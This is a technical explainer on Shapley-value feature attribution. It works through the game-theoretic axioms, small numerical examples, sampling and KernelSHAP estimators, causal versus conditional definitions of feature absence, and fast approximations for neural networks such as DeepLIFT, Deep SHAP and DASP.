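# Shapley-value feature attribution for complex models: causal variants and polynomial-time approximations

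## Dividing a prediction among its inputs: the Shapley value and its cost

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a team earns among its members according to what each adds. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can gain by acting together, and Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953. Machine-learning researchers have since applied it to trained models, treating a model's inputs as the team and its prediction as the earnings, so that the rule gives each input a share of the prediction. SHAP, a framework and software package from 2017, made this a common way to explain complex models.

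Applying the Shapley value to a model's predictions raises two difficulties. Each added input roughly doubles the length of the exact calculation. Someone also has to decide what the model would have predicted if an input had been missing, and knowledge of causes can matter to that decision.

A model here is a function f that takes n features, written x = (x1, …, xn), and returns one number, such as a predicted price or the probability that a picture shows a seven. A feature is a single input, such as a pixel or a patient's age. We explain the prediction f(x) by giving each feature a score, called its attribution, for its contribution to that number. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, trained a network to estimate the severity of Parkinson's disease on a scale from 0 to 176. Its 18 features were age,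 sex and 16 measurements of the voice. For one man the network predicted 23.29, and according to the attributions, his sex raised the prediction while his age lowered it. Attributions describe the network, so if it has picked up a correlation with no medical meaning, a faithful explanation will include that correlation too.

Raising and lowering need a starting point, and the name for it is the baseline. Some researchers use the model's output on a reference input, often all zeros. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use the average prediction over the data. Either way the attributions, written φ(1) to φ(n), should account for the whole distance from the baseline to the prediction:

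f(x) = baseline + φ(1) + φ(2) + … + φ(n)

Many sets of scores satisfy this equation. Picking one of them is the problem that Shapley had solved for teams.

### Shapley's rule

Game theory assumed that players could put a value on any prospect. In *A value for n-person games*, Shapley (1953) wanted those prospects to include having to play a game, which meant working out what a place in the game is worth to each player. He assumed that the players cooperate and can transfer their gains to one another, as with money. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described this value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

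A coalition S is any subset of the team N, including the empty set and the whole team. The value function v gives the amount v(S) that each coalition S could earn on its own. When player i joins S, the earnings change by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is i's marginal contribution to S.

That contribution depends on who is already there. *The Shapley value*, a set of lecture notes from Université Paris-Dauphine, gives an example with three players who earn nothing alone. Players 1 and 2 together earn 90, players 1 and 3 earn 80, players 2 and 3 earn 70, and all three earn 120. If they arrive in the order 1, 2, 3 and each is paid what they add, player 1 gets nothing, player 2 gets 90 and player 3 gets 30. In the order 3, 2, 1, player 1 gets 50, player 2 gets 70 and player 3 gets nothing. The payments total 120 in every order, but arriving early is a disadvantage. Shapley's rule removes this disadvantage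 by averaging each player's payment over all six orders, which gives players 1, 2 and 3 payments of 45, 40 and 35.

In general there are n! orders, and with P standing for the players who come before i in a given order, the Shapley value of i is

φ(i) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Many orders repeat the same difference, because the arrangement of the players within P does not matter, nor does the arrangement of those who come after i. A coalition S comes immediately before i in |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! of the orders, where |S| is the number of its members. Collecting equal terms gives the second form:

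φ(i) = the sum, over all S without i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

With three players the weights are 2/6 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two single players, and 2/6 for the pair.

Other rules might also look fair, so the case for averaging over orders rests on four properties. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) translates these properties from teams to models.

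- Efficiency: the attributions sum to v(N) − v(∅), the prediction minus the baseline. Some papers call this completeness.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two value functions, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. An ensemble that averages two models therefore gets the average of their attributions.
- Null player: a feature that changes no coalition's value gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them get the same attribution.

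An example from *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) illustrates the last two. In a parliament where 51 of 100 votes pass a law, two parties hold 46 seats each, one holds 5, and three hold a single seat each. The single-seat parties get zero power because none of them can turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Any two of the larger three parties make a majority, so the party with 5 seats is as useful to a coalition as either party with 46, and each of the three gets a third of the power.

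Shapley proved that the average above is the only rule with all four properties. His own list had three. In Narahari's presentation (*The Shapley Value*, 2012), a single "carrier" axiom covers both efficiency and the null-player property by requiring any group that includes every player who makes a difference to divide the whole worth among its members.

Linearity is the hardest of the four axioms to defend on grounds of fairness. Serrano regards its additive part as mostly a mathematical convenience, and the Dauphine notes question it when playing two games together changes how people behave in each. That worry matters less for models, because adding two functions changes neither of them. In 1985 H. P. Young replaced linearity and the null-player property with the requirement that a player's payoff depend only on that player's marginal contributions, and still arrived at the same rule.

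### A three-feature network

This example uses a network with a single unit, f = max(0, a1 + a2 + a3). The unit adds the features' contributions and replaces a negative total with zero, a step called a rectifier that is common in deep networks. For this input, the contributions are a = (2, 1, −2), so the prediction is max(0, 1) = 1. An absent feature contributes 0. The three features form eight coalitions.

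| Coalition S | Sum of contributions | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 2 | 2 |
| {2} | 1 | 1 |
| {3} | −2 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 3 | 3 |
| {1, 3} | 0 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | −1 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 |

The marginal contributions follow by subtraction.

| Order of arrival | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
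| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | −7 |
| Shapley value (total / 6) | 1.333 | 0.833 | −1.167 |

The three values sum to 1, which is the prediction minus a baseline of 0. The coalition form gives the same result with fewer terms. For feature 1, the sum is (2/6)(2 − 0) + (1/6)(3 − 1) + (1/6)(0 − 0) + (2/6)(1 − 0) = 8/6.

The rectifier makes the features interact. Without it, every row of the table would be 2, 1, −2, and no averaging would be needed. When feature 3 is added first, its −2 changes nothing because the output is already zero and cannot fall further. When it is added after feature 1, it lowers the output by 2. Its attribution of −1.167 is the average of its contributions over all the orderings.

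Occlusion, a faster method, removes one feature at a time from the full input and records the drop in output. Here it gives 1, 1 and −2, which sum to 0 although the prediction is 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that occlusion and several other fast methods yield exact Shapley values for a linear model with a zero baseline. In this example, a single rectifier is enough to make occlusion's values differ from the Shapley values.

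Both sets of lecture notes prove the theorem with elementary games, one for each non-empty coalition T. Each game has value 1 if every member of T is present and 0 otherwise. The four properties allow only one division of this value. Players outside T are null players and get nothing, while the members of T are interchangeable and get equal shares, which by efficiency are 1/|T| each. Any value function with v(∅) = 0 can be written as a weighted sum of elementary games in exactly one way, so linearity determines each player's share. For the same network, the weights are 2 for {1}, 1 for {2}, −2 for {1, 3}, −1 for {2, 3} and 1 for {1, 2, 3}. Feature 1 gets its own 2, half of −2 and a third of 1, which is 1.333 as before. Feature 3 gets half of −2, half of −1 and a third of 1, which is −1.167.

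### Counting the coalitions

Each feature is either in or out of a coalition, so three features have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 coalitions and n features have 2^n. We measure computation in model evaluations, where one evaluation is one run of the model on one input. If each coalition needs one evaluation, explaining one prediction exactly takes 2^n evaluations. The same coalition values work for every feature. Using the order form literally, by going through every order of the features, would take far more computation, because 18 features have about 6.4 million billion orders.

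The Parkinson's network has 2^18 = 262,144 coalitions. Ancona and colleagues evaluated all of them for 100 cases, about 26 million runs in total, to get exact values against which to check faster methods. They put the practical limit at 20 to 25 features. On a machine that runs a model a million times a second, 25 features take about half a minute, 40 take almost 13 days, and 60 take more than 36,000 years. Ancona and colleagues also tested images of handwritten digits, which have only 784 pixels but 2^784 coalitions, a number 237 digits long.

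A machine a thousand times as fast raises this limit by only about ten features. The count can also understate the work. If v(S) is an average over, say, 100 ways of filling in the absent features, each coalition requires 100 model runs instead of one.

Following the definition directly takes 2^n evaluations, but some functions allow a shortcut. A linear model needs no enumeration, and for the maximum of n inputs, a common operation in image networks, the number of evaluations grows only with n². For models in general, researchers have mostly used estimates from a sample of coalitions or approximations that exploit the model's structure, and proofs of when exact computation is hard came later.

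### What it means for a feature to be absent

When two members of a team work without the third, anyone can check what they earn. But a network with 18 inputs needs all 18 values to run, so someone has to choose what replaces the missing ones, and that choice defines v(S). Shapley's theorem does not help with this choice. He assumed that the value function already represented the game adequately, and his theorem singles out one way to divide a given v.

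The choice of what an absent feature contributes can change every attribution. In the three-feature network, an absent feature contributed 0. Suppose instead that feature 3 nearly always contributes −2, so the analyst lets it contribute −2 when absent too. Feature 3 now makes no difference to any coalition and gets zero. Features 1 and 2 each give an output of 0 alone, since 2 − 2 and 1 − 2 both produce 0, but together they give 1. The attributions become 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The model, input, prediction and baseline output are unchanged, and both sets of scores satisfy all four axioms.

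A single stand-in value is often arbitrary, so v(S) is usually the model's mean output when the features in S are held at their actual values and the others are drawn from some distribution. In 2019 and 2020, researchers disagreed about whether that distribution should depend on the known values. Part of the difficulty is that it can depend on them in two ways, because learning that a variable has some value differs from setting it to that value.

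Hotels in a seaside town illustrate the difference. Season affects temperature, and it also affects hotel occupancy because people take their holidays in summer. Suppose that temperature itself has no effect on occupancy. A causal graph represents such assumptions with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, here from season to temperature and from season to occupancy. Season is a confounder, a common cause that makes temperature and occupancy move together although neither affects the other.

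The numbers in this example are invented. Half the days fall in summer and half in winter. Summer days are warm 80% of the time and winter days 20%. Hotels are 90% full in summer and 50% full in winter, so the average over the year is 70%. A visitor who observes a warm day can infer that it is summer with probability 0.8, and should expect occupancy of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%, which is 12 points above the average. If a machine warmed the air over the town on days chosen without regard to season, half of those days would still fall in winter, so expected occupancy would stay at 70%.

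The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to distinguish observing a value from setting it. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X equals x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y when something outside the system sets X to x. On the graph, the intervention deletes every arrow that points into X and leaves the others in place. Warming the air deletes the arrow from season to temperature, so a warm day no longer gives any information about the season.

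The same distinction applies when computing v(S) for a model that predicts occupancy from season and temperature. Suppose the coalition contains only temperature, and the day is warm. If the analyst conditions on the observed temperature, the absent season is summer with probability 0.8. Under do(temperature = warm), the probability is 0.5. The two calculations agree for the coalition that contains only season, because season affects temperature and setting the season would therefore change the temperature too. If temperature affected season instead, the calculations would agree for temperature alone and differ for season alone. An analyst cannot determine the causal direction from observational data on the two features. Heskes and colleagues show this by constructing four causal models of a pair of features, all with the same observational distribution but with different effects of intervention.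 Computing v(S) from interventions therefore requires some knowledge of the causes.

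## 2010 to 2017: sampling, weighted regression and SHAP

The Shapley value reached data analysis through linear regression. When the inputs to a regression are correlated, its coefficients don't reliably show which inputs matter. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, treated the inputs as players and divided up R², the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains. Suppose one input alone explains 50% of the variance, another alone explains 40%, and the two together explain 60%. Averaging over both orders of adding the inputs credits the first with (50 + 20)/2 = 35 percentage points and the second with (40 + 10)/2 = 25. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, calls this a reinvention, since Lindeman, Merenda and Gold had proposed the same averaging in 1980 without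 the game theory.

These shares describe a regression's fit to a whole dataset and do not explain individual predictions. The method also fits a separate regression for every subset of inputs, which is impractical for a model that takes hours to train.

### Sampling the orders

By 2008 there were general methods for explaining one prediction of any classifier, but like occlusion they changed one feature at a time. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) shows how this fails on the logical expression 1 OR 1. Changing either input leaves the result at 1, so neither input gets any credit. Their method treats an unknown input as equally likely to be 0 or 1. With both unknown, the expected result is 3/4, and learning that either input is 1 raises it to 1. The first input revealed adds 1/4 and the second adds nothing, so averaging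 over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 1/8.

For larger models, the exact calculation has to cover every coalition and, within each coalition, every combination of values for the absent features. In game theory, *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (Castro, Gómez and Tejada, 2009) had already avoided enumerating every coalition by estimating the values from a random sample of player orders. The method, which the software library shapiq still offers as permutation sampling, draws an order, adds the players one by one and records how much each changes the coalition's value. One order of n players needs only n + 1 coalition values, and the contributions within it always sum to v(N) − v(∅), so the estimates satisfy efficiency however small the sample.

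Štrumbelj and Kononenko sampled the absent values as well. To estimate the attribution of feature i for an input x, their algorithm repeats these steps m times:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Draw a random input y.
3. Build an input that takes feature i and all the features before it from x, and the rest from y.
4. Build another that is identical except that feature i also comes from y.
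5. Run the model on both and record the first output minus the second.

The estimate is the average of the m differences. φ(i) is the unweighted average of this difference over all pairs of an order and an input y, and each draw picks one of those pairs with equal probability, so the estimate is unbiased, with expected value φ(i).

Any one estimate will still have some error. If a single difference has variance σ², the sum of m independent differences has variance mσ², and their average has variance mσ²/m² = σ²/m. The typical error is therefore σ/√m. In the three-feature network from the previous section, feature 1 contributed 2, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 1 in the six orders. These contributions have a standard deviation of 0.745, so a sample of 100 orders gives a typical error of about 0.075. Each extra decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many samples, so reducing the error to 0.0075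 takes 10,000 orders.

That formula does not include the number of features. For a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, σ² cannot exceed 1, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate that about 65,000 samples per feature are enough to put 99% of estimates within 0.01 of the true value. Each sample takes two model evaluations, so if each coalition needs only one, evaluating every coalition takes fewer evaluations than sampling for models with up to 21 features. With more features, sampling takes fewer, and the difference grows quickly.

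Measured variances were lower than the worst case. Across 23 datasets and eight kinds of classifier, the largest σ² for any feature was 0.44. On synthetic data with few enough features to compute exact answers, about a thousand samples per feature gave a reasonably small error. Most explanations took less than a minute on a laptop, but one model needed more than an hour per explanation on a dataset with 279 features. A follow-up, *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013), allocated more of the samples to features with higher variance and replaced the random draws with a sequence that covers the space more evenly. It also reported a controlled experiment with 122 students, whose understanding of a model seemed to improve when they saw the feature contributions.

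### Quantitative input influence

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, approached the problem from discrimination law. They imagine a moving company that uses a model to choose whom to hire. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are both inputs, and both correlate with the decisions. Which one the model uses matters legally, because the company could defend a strength requirement as a business necessity. In the example, the share of women hired does not change when the analyst replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random value, but it does change when the analyst replaces lifting ability in the same way, so the model is using lifting ability.

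This is an intervention on the model's inputs. The random value is drawn from the input's own distribution, independently of everything else about the applicant, so the input is no longer correlated with the others. Datta and colleagues tested four types of classifier on census and arrest data, training each model with gender as an input and then without it. For logistic regression on the census data, removing gender barely changed the correlation between gender and predicted income, from 0.218 to 0.215, while the measured influence of gender fell from 0.036 to zero. Zero influence therefore doesn't prove equal outcomes, because other inputs can stand in for gender. To find these stand-ins, they also measured each input's influence on the gap in outcomes between groups. In another income classifier, marital status contributed more to the gap between men and women than sex did.

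For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined in the census data, replacing any single input left the classification unchanged. They therefore replaced sets of inputs together, defined v(S) as the resulting change, and averaged marginal contributions with the Shapley formula. This method starts with the full input and randomizes features, whereas earlier methods started with no features known and added them. Reversing each feature order turns one calculation into the other, so the attributions are the same. They are marginal Shapley values, in which absent features are drawn from their joint distribution regardless of the values of the known features.

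One of their examples is a 23-year-old man from Vietnam whom the model classified as having a low income, although he had capital gains of more than $14,000. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 were in that class. The largest negative attributions went to his marital status, relationship and education, not to his ethnicity or country of origin, as he might have suspected. Reports like this took 7 to 9 seconds for three of the model types and about 42 minutes for the fourth, a support vector machine, which is slow to evaluate.

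### SHAP

By 2017 there were many competing methods, and it was unclear how they related to one another. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed treating an explanation as a model in its own right, one simple enough to read. Let z(i) be 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. An additive explanation has the form

g(z) = φ(0) + φ(1)z(1) + … + φ(n)z(n)

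where φ(0) is the baseline. Six existing methods fit this form. Three of them were Shapley methods: the regression approach, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling, and quantitative input influence. The others were LIME, which fits a linear model to a complex model's outputs on altered copies of the input, and two methods that pass a prediction back through the layers of a neural network, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation.

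Lundberg and Lee required three properties. Local accuracy is another name for efficiency. Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature missing from the original input. Consistency requires that if a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in a second model as in the first, its score must not be lower in the second. Under their theorem, only the Shapley values satisfy all three, and they conclude that any additive method producing other scores must violate local accuracy or consistency.

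The theorem relies on H. P. Young's 1985 result, which also assumed symmetry. Lundberg and Lee treat symmetry as redundant, but the three-feature network provides a counterexample. A rule that always adds the features in the order 1, 2, 3 gives them scores of 2, 1 and −2, which sum to the prediction. Each score is one of that feature's marginal contributions, so raising all of those contributions cannot lower the score, and a missing feature would get zero. The rule therefore has all three properties, but its scores are not the Shapley values. The theorem holds if symmetry is also assumed.

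### KernelSHAP: Shapley values from a regression

LIME finds its linear model by weighted least squares, with weights that its designers chose by judgment. Lundberg and Lee looked for weights that would make the same regression return Shapley values, and called the result KernelSHAP. For a coalition of size s, with C(n, s) standing for the number of coalitions of that size, the weight is

w(s) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

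KernelSHAP chooses the scores that minimize

the sum, over all S except ∅ and N, of w(s) × [v(S) − v(∅) − the sum of φ(i) for i in S]²

The weight formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, which gives them infinite weight. The explanation must therefore fit both exactly, so φ(0) = v(∅) and the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅).

In the three-feature network, w(1) and w(2) both equal 1/3, so all six remaining coalitions have equal weight. Let the scores be a, b and c, with a + b + c = 1. Coalition {1} has value 2, so its squared error is (a − 2)². Coalition {2, 3} has value 0, so its squared error is (b + c)², which equals (a − 1)² because the scores sum to 1. These two errors add up to (a − 2)² + (a − 1)², which is smallest at a = 1.5. The same steps give 2(b − 1)² for feature 2, smallest at b = 1, and c² + (c + 2)² for feature 3, smallest at c = −1. Those three scores sum to 1.5,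 which is 0.5 too high. All three expressions rise equally steeply around their minimum, so subtracting a third of the excess from each score corrects the sum with the smallest increase in total error. The resulting scores are the Shapley values, 1.333, 0.833 and −1.167.

The general argument compares two features, i and j. At the minimum, moving a little credit from j to i cannot reduce the error. Such a move affects only coalitions that contain exactly one of the two, and these come in pairs, T ∪ {i} and T ∪ {j}, where T contains neither. Setting the change in error to zero gives

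φ(i) − φ(j) = the weighted average, over all T, of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j})

with weights proportional to w(t + 1), where t is the size of T. Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the formula for i produces the same average, with weights t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)!. Those are exactly w(t + 1) × n/(n − 1). The regression and the Shapley formula therefore agree on the difference between every pair of features. They also agree on the total, so they must agree on every score.

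Economists had this result much earlier. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, credit it to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues. Lundberg and Lee mention in a footnote that they came across the parallel while preparing their paper.

Solving the full regression still takes all 2^n coalition values. Fitting it to a sample reduces the computation because each sampled coalition helps to estimate every feature's score at once. The weights also show which coalitions matter most. With 15 features, a coalition of one feature, or of all but one, has 1,716 times the weight of a coalition of seven. A regression on a sample is not guaranteed to be unbiased, though *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) found the bias negligible compared with the reduction in variance. Lundberg and Lee also sketched faster versions for particular kinds of model, including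 Deep SHAP for neural networks.

### The experiments

Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP's efficiency by explaining one input to each of two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. They tracked the estimate for a single feature as the number of model evaluations grew, repeating each estimate 200 times. KernelSHAP's estimates varied less than those from Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method for the same number of evaluations, while LIME's could converge to a different value. The KernelSHAP runs used a lasso, a penalty that pushes small scores to zero. This suits a tree that doesn't use 97 of its features, but Ancona and colleagues point out that such a penalty introduces bias.

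They then asked people recruited online to divide up credit in two small stories. In one, which 30 people answered, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has either a fever or a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, the first symptom adds 5 and the second takes away 3, so each has a Shapley value of 1 when averaged over the two orders. In the other, which 52 people answered, three men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right and together won $5, a dollar for each correct answer by the best of them. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and nothing. In both stories, the most common answer matched the Shapley values and was further from the values given by LIME and DeepLIFT.

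One of the paper's NIPS 2017 reviewers objected that these cases favored SHAP. The reviewer described a network unit that detects a pattern and outputs zero unless the match is good enough. If the unit is shown random noise and outputs zero, a person might well say that no pixel mattered. Shapley values can still be positive for the pixels that happen to resemble the pattern and negative for the rest. The objection is fair, because two stories with two or three inputs each are weak evidence about how people would judge an explanation of a large model.

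A final test used a network that recognizes handwritten digits. For 20 images, each method chose 20% of the pixels to mask to turn an 8 into a 3. Methods whose attributions were closer to the Shapley values shifted the network's output further toward 3. KernelSHAP used 50,000 samples per explanation, a large number for a 784-pixel image.

### A conditional definition and a marginal calculation

Lundberg and Lee defined the value of a coalition as a conditional expectation, the model's average output over cases that share the known feature values:

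v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Here X_S stands for the features in S and x_S for their actual values. Shapley values computed from this v are conditional Shapley values. Estimating them requires the distribution of the absent features for every possible set of known ones, which is hard to learn from data. So they assumed that the features are independent. Under that assumption the known values carry no information about the others, and the absent features can come from their ordinary distribution:

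v(S) ≈ E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Datta and colleagues had reached this marginal calculation by intervening on inputs, without assuming independence. In their 2013 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko had also started with a conditional definition and then assumed independent features.

The two versions can differ a lot when features are correlated. In the seaside hotel example, a model might ignore temperature and predict 90% occupancy in summer and 50% in winter. On a warm summer day it predicts 90%, 20 points above the average of 70%. Under the conditional definition, knowing only that the day is warm raises the expected prediction to 82%, so temperature gets (12 + 0)/2 = 6 points and season gets 14. Under the marginal definition, temperature gets nothing and season gets all 20.

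Lundberg and Lee presented the marginal average as an approximation to the conditional one. Some researchers accepted the conditional definition and worked on computing it more accurately, while Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal average was the right quantity.

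## 2017 to 2021: polynomial-time approximations built for deep networks

Sampling and KernelSHAP need only a model's outputs, so they work on any model, but they can take thousands of runs. For a neural network, the analyst also has every weight and intermediate value. Between 2017 and 2021, several groups used that information to approximate Shapley values in time that grows polynomially with the number of features. Most of them replaced each absent feature with a fixed value, usually zero, instead of choosing a distribution to draw it from, so v(S) takes a single run. Chen, Covert and colleagues call Shapley values defined this way baseline Shapley values in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022).

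### Attributions from a backward pass

Training a network involves calculating how its output would respond to a small change in each value inside it. This calculation works back from the output layer by layer and takes about as much computation as running the network. Continuing it back to the input gives the slope of the output, or gradient, for all n features at once. Gradient × Input multiplies each feature's value by its slope.

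In a linear model with weights w, the output's slope with respect to feature i is w(i) everywhere. If absent features are set to zero, adding feature i to any coalition changes the output by w(i)x(i), so this product is the feature's exact Shapley value.

In other models, the slope describes only the immediate neighborhood of the input. For example, a unit that computes max(0, x − 1) outputs 2 at x = 3 and 0 at the baseline x = 0, but Gradient × Input gives x a score of 3. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, corrects this by moving all the features together from the baseline to their actual values and averaging the slope along the way. In this example, the slope is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so the score is 2/3 × 3 = 2. The scores always sum to the prediction minus the baseline output.

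Ancona and colleagues explain that Integrated Gradients computes Aumann-Shapley values, a 1974 extension of Shapley's rule to games with infinitely many players who each contribute almost nothing. In effect, the extension adds a tiny slice of every feature at each step, whereas Shapley's original rule adds each feature whole. They question how well this suits a model with a limited number of features, any of which may matter a great deal.

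DeepLIFT, published by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje in 2017, runs the network on the actual input and on a reference input. It then works backward, splitting the change in each unit's value among the units that feed it. Under its Rescale rule, the multiplier for a rectifier is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. The resulting input scores sum to the total change in the network's output, but they depend on the network's internal structure, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores.

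In the three-feature network f = max(0, a1 + a2 + a3) with a = (2, 1, −2), the sum rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The slope is 1 along the whole path, including at the input, and the Rescale multiplier is 1/1 = 1. Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT Rescale therefore all give (2, 1, −2), the same values they would give without the rectifier. The exact Shapley values are (1.333, 0.833, −1.167), because in some coalitions feature 3 has nothing to reduce.

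A small change to the input makes the problem clearer. If feature 3 contributes −2.99, these methods give (2, 1, −2.99). If it contributes −3.01, the total is negative, so the slope and every score become zero, even though the output has changed by only 0.01. The Shapley values are about (1, 0.5, −1.5) in both cases. Ancona and colleagues list this kind of continuity as one of the properties an attribution method should have.

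DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule handles rectifiers better by treating the positive and negative contributions as two players. In the original example, the positive contributions total 3 and the negative contribution is −2. The positive contributions raise the output by 3 if added first and by 1 if added second, for an average of 2. The negative contribution changes the output by 0 if added first and by −2 if added second, for an average of −1. RevealCancel splits the positive average between features 1 and 2 in proportion to their contributions, which gives attributions of (1.333, 0.667, −1).

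### Why Shapley values cannot be chained

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper proposed Deep SHAP, which combines DeepLIFT's backward pass with Shapley values for small parts of the network. Sums, rectifiers and maximums are simple enough that their Shapley values can be calculated with formulas. For each part, Deep SHAP divides an input's Shapley value by the difference between that input and its reference value to get a multiplier. It then combines the multipliers layer by layer, as the chain rule combines derivatives.

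The chain rule is exact for slopes but not for Shapley values, as the three-feature network shows. Its sum is linear, with exact Shapley values of 2, 1 and −2. Its rectifier has one input, which gets all the credit when input and output both move from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. Both steps are exact, but multiplying them gives 2, 1 and −2 again, which are not the whole network's Shapley values. The multiplier reflects only the rectifier's behavior at totals of 0 and 1, while the Shapley values also depend on its behavior at the coalitions' other totals of 3, 2, −1 and −2.

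According to Ancona and colleagues, Deep SHAP is equivalent to DeepLIFT Rescale when the baseline is fixed at zero. Averaging over many reference inputs turns Deep SHAP into an estimate of marginal Shapley values, with computation time proportional to the size of the network and the number of references. The method is fast, but using more references does not remove the error from chaining.

### DASP: one average for each coalition size

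Ancona and colleagues wanted an approximation that kept track of the coalitions without running the network on each of them. Their method is called Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, or DASP. It starts from an exact identity that Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings had used in 2008 for voting games. In a random order, feature i is equally likely to have 0, 1, 2 or any other number of features before it, up to n − 1. Its Shapley value is therefore a plain average over coalition sizes:

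φ(i) = (1/n) × the sum, for k from 0 to n − 1, of {E_k[v(S ∪ {i})] − E_k[v(S)]}

E_k is the average over all coalitions of k features that exclude i. With 18 features, there are 24,310 such coalitions of size 8. DASP estimates the network's average output over these coalitions from the distribution of their total inputs to the first layer.

For a feature i and a size k, the calculation has these steps:

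1. For each unit in the first layer, find the mean μ and variance σ² of the contributions of the other n − 1 features.
2. Treat the total contribution of a random coalition of k of those features as a Gaussian variable, with mean kμ and variance kσ²(n − 1 − k)/(n − 2).
3. Make a second copy in which feature i is present. Its mean is higher by i's own contribution, and its variance is the same.
4. Pass both copies through the rest of the network, carrying a mean and a variance for every unit in place of a single value.
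5. Subtract the mean output without i from the mean output with i.

The average of these differences over all k is the attribution.

The extra factor in step 2's variance corrects for drawing the k contributions without replacement, since a coalition cannot contain the same feature twice. Independent draws would give a variance of kσ². The factor reaches zero at k = n − 1, where only one coalition is possible. The published pseudocode instead multiplies σ² by k(n − k)/(n − 1), which is correct for draws from all n features and leaves a variance of σ² at k = n − 1. The two variances differ by at most σ². This difference matters little with hundreds of features, but with three it would change feature 2's score from 0.87 to 0.73.

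Step 4 uses lightweight probabilistic networks, which Gast and Roth developed in 2018 to track input uncertainty through a network. An affine layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants, and it transforms the means in the same way. Each new variance is the sum of the old variances, each multiplied by its squared weight. Convolution and average pooling are also linear, so similar rules apply to them.

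For a rectifier, let H(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and let h(t) be its density at t. If the input has mean m and standard deviation s, the output has

mean = m × H(m/s) + s × h(m/s)

variance = (m² + s²) × H(m/s) + m × s × h(m/s) − mean²

Max pooling outputs the largest of several values. For two independent Gaussian inputs with means m1 and m2 and standard deviations s1 and s2, let r = √(s1² + s2²) and d = (m1 − m2)/r. The mean of their maximum is m1 × H(d) + m2 × H(−d) + r × h(d), and its variance has a similar formula. DASP treats the maximum as Gaussian, although it is not.

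With n features and n sizes, there are n² differences to calculate, each requiring two passes. A pass that carries variances takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs, so the total is roughly 4n² ordinary runs. That is 1,296 for 18 features, compared with 262,144 coalitions. For a digit image with 784 pixels it is about 2.5 million, which is polynomial but still slow. Ancona and colleagues therefore also use only K evenly spaced sizes, which reduces the number of runs from order n² to order Kn. With ten sizes, the digit image would need about 31,000 runs.

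### DASP on the three-feature network

For feature 1, the other contributions are 1 and −2, so μ = −0.5 and σ² = 2.25. At size 0 the only coalition is empty, and adding feature 1 raises the output from 0 to 2. At size 2 the only coalition is {2, 3}, with a total of −1, and adding feature 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. At size 1, DASP treats the total as Gaussian with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1.5, which gives the rectifier a mean output of 0.381. Adding feature 1 raises the input's mean to 1.5 and the mean output to 1.625, a difference of 1.244. The true average at size 1 is 1, because adding feature 1 raises the output by 2 for {2} and by 0 for {3}.

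| | Size 0 | Size 1 (exact value) | Size 2 | DASP | Exact Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2 | 1.244 (1) | 1 | 1.415 | 1.333 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 0.598 (0.5) | 1 | 0.866 | 0.833 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | −1.459 (−1.5) | −2 | −1.153 | −1.167 |

The three scores sum to 1.13, but the prediction minus the baseline is 1, so DASP does not satisfy efficiency. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a simple repair for sampling estimates, which is to split the gap equally among the features. This never increases the overall distance from the exact values, and here it gives corrected scores of 1.372, 0.823 and −1.195.

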